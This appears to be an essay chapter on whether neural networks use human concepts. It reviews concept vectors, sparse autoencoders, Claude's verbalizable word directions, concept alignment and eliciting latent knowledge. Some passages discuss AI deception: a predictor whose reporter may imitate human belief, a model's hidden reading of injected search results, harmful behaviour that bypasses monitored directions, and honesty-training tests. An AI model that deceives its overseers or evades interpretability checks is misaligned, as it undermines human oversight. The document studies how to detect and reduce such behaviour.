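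It is hard to say how much of a real network cannot be described in human terms, partly because the tools for finding human concepts are unreliable. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that researchers learn from examples of a human concept. It finds that a vector labelled "striped" may also represent red, so a test of whether stripes affect a classifier's decision may include the effect of red without anyone noticing. A vector may also represent only stripes on the left of a picture.

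The vectors also don't carry over exactly from one layer to the next. If the next layer applies ReLU, adding 1 to a neuron's value raises the output by 1 when the value is 2 but leaves the output at zero when the value is −3, so no single vector in the later layer can match both effects.

In a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues found that entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable, and that the choice of comparison pictures could substantially change what a vector meant. They recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected relationships, and mapping where in the picture a vector responds. A mislabelled vector doesn't show that the network lacks the human concept, because the network may have a clean element for stripes, for example, that the investigator's examples failed to isolate.

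Sparse autoencoders have a different fault, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. Some of the error comes from the training objective. Suppose an activation is exactly a times one dictionary direction. The autoencoder chooses a coefficient f to minimise

(a − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9. The autoencoder has found exactly the right feature and still leaves a tenth of the activation unexplained.

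Other errors may be undiscovered features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part therefore affects behaviour. It also seems to have some structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a linear function. We can't infer from these results how much of the error is foreign to people, because an autoencoder can miss familiar concepts too.

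### What a language model can put into words

Language models can answer questions about their own processing, which gives researchers another way to look for the limits of human terms. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal states of Anthropic's Claude models can be put into words. They found a direction for each word, or piece of a word, in the model's vocabulary:

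1. Measure how a tiny change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 text samples, to get a matrix J.
3. Multiply J by the matrix W that turns final activations into scores for words. Each row of WJ is the direction for one word.

The averaging picks out states that generally make the model more likely to produce a word, rather than states that happen to lead to it in one sentence.

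There are more of these directions than dimensions, and together they typically span the whole activation space. But only about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and that many explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. A description that used all the directions could therefore be exact for any state, but one short enough to read leaves out most of the state. This is close to the case of a shared span with different bases.

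The small part of a concept's vector that can be put into words has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's vectors for various concepts into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for 6–7% of a vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the model's activations, they swapped its choice for another item. Swapping only the combination put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 5%.

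The word directions also matter for some reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. "Spider" was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the text. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to 6. In a larger set of such questions, swapping the part of the representation that could be put into words changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%.

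In the bank's network, the named concepts account for two thirds of the variance in the state but only 15% of the variance in the score. In Claude, a much smaller share of the state produces most of the effect on these answers. The share of activation variance we can describe is therefore a poor guide to how much of a decision we can explain.

Some information affects behaviour without passing through the word directions. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers were active among the word directions. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers became active and the model answered 46. The researchers then replaced every active number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. This changed the answer to 65, but it did not affect where the model broke the line when continuing the passage.

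Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this division with the difference between brain activity that people can describe, such as planning a shopping trip, and activity they can't, such as controlling their breathing. The hidden information can still be familiar to people. The length of a line, for example, is an ordinary human concept, and the model can report it when the question calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features outside the word directions mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

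The method is poorly suited to finding concepts that only the machine has, because it describes everything in existing words. Even some familiar concepts are hard to read. "Blackmail", for example, appears only as the fragment "black". The researchers also found word lists they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single word, or something they failed to recognise.

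### Shared concepts and shared values

People disagree about whether machines need human concepts to follow human values. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that machines do, because what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. A machine can infer the wrong values from people's behaviour if it assumes that they see the situation as it does.

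Suppose a woman walks around a building for ten minutes when she could have cut through it in four. A robot that knows about the back door, and assumes she does too, will conclude that she prefers the longer walk enough to take at least six extra minutes. But if her idea of the building doesn't include a back door, she may just want to arrive quickly. Rane and colleagues analysed this kind of error mathematically and proposed that machines should infer people's concepts and values together. In their experiments, people took an agent's concepts into account when interpreting its actions.

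Human-like representations can also help a machine learn values from limited feedback. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, had agents choose among described actions and learn from people's ratings of those actions. Agents whose judgements of similarity were closer to people's made safer choices during learning and generalised better to new actions. This makes sense, because an agent that learns that reading a friend's diary is wrong should expect opening the friend's letters to be wrong too. An agent that groups the diary with other books could instead conclude that reading those books is wrong.

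This is good evidence that similarity helps in simple choices, but it doesn't show that the machine needs the same basis. Similarities don't determine the axes, so an agent might learn human values well and still be hard to explain. Conversely, a machine could share our concept of harm and name it correctly while being trained to cause harm. Shared concepts let us state more precisely what we want, but they don't make the machine pursue it.

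### Getting a machine to tell what it knows

Concepts also matter when a machine represents something that people can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and includes a predictor that forecasts what the security cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of a camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, even though the video looks normal.

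To find out, researchers could train a second system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One would translate the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms, and the other would predict what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video is deceptive, which is when the question matters most.

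If the predictor has a single element that represents whether the diamond is in the vault, the honest translation is short, and a preference for simple reporters may be enough to select the honest one. If the predictor divides the world differently, the translation could be long, and a reporter that imitates human beliefs could be simpler. A shared basis would therefore make the problem easier, while a shared span would guarantee only that a translation exists, however long it is.

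However, researchers only need a way to express the human question in the predictor's terms, not names for everything it represents. Even if the predictor had many concepts that people lack (M−H), researchers could still find out about the diamond, as long as its concepts could express "the diamond is in the vault".

Gurnee and colleagues' method avoids the training problem because it computes word directions from the model without using correct answers. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic. The model's reply ignored the results, but the method revealed an assessment that the reply left out. As the model read the results, "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were among the most active words.

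The absence of such words does not prove that a model is honest. The directions show what a model is likely to output, which may differ from what it has computed to be true. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the word directions, as the line breaks did.

### The costs of translating, teaching and retraining

Translation doesn't change the machine, and a rough version takes little work. Researchers compute one matrix per layer for the word directions and can then use it to read the model's activations on any text. Translating into phrases takes more work. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained two additional models to describe the activations of Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten short phrases. The phrases explained 31% of the variance, but this was after a rescaling that makes all directions vary equally, so we can't compare the figure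 directly with the 10% for single words. For a scenario about blackmail, the readings included the phrase "expose his affair and", which is far more informative than "black". But a more flexible translator can add more that isn't in the activations, and these additions can be harder to notice in fluent phrases than in a list of disconnected words.

Teaching people a concept, as Schut and colleagues tried with four chess grandmasters, makes sense when the concept is useful enough to justify the time. It helps only those who have studied the concept, and they still have to explain it to everyone else.

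Training the machine towards human concepts saves its users this work, but it can reduce accuracy or give them a false sense of understanding. A concept bottleneck model loses information if the list of concepts is incomplete. Researchers can let the missing information bypass the bottleneck, but then the named concepts no longer explain the whole decision. Without a bypass, the missing information may leak into the named concepts, as position leaked into shape and size. Adjusting a vision model to match human similarity judgements is less restrictive, but doesn't by itself give the model human axes.

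Gurnee and colleagues used a gentler form of training, teaching Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then had the model summarise, without interruption, work in which an agent had invented a software bug, and a grader scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. After training, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Directions in the model corresponding to words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had also become more active, and removing 176 such directions raised the score to 0.22.

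On another test, in which the model was told to deceive users, the training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions the researchers had identified raised it only to 0.23, so much of the improvement came from changes they hadn't identified. Those directions alone would therefore only partly explain the model's new behaviour.

The best remedy depends on how the concepts differ. If the bank's third number is a long mixture of familiar concepts, translation may be enough, and a new word would make the explanation shorter. If no combination of familiar concepts predicts it, the bank could try to teach its staff what the number represents, or build a model that doesn't use it and accept less accurate scores. If the number already has a name, the bank should first test that name by changing what it refers to in some test applications, keeping everything else fixed, and checking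 whether the number changes as expected.
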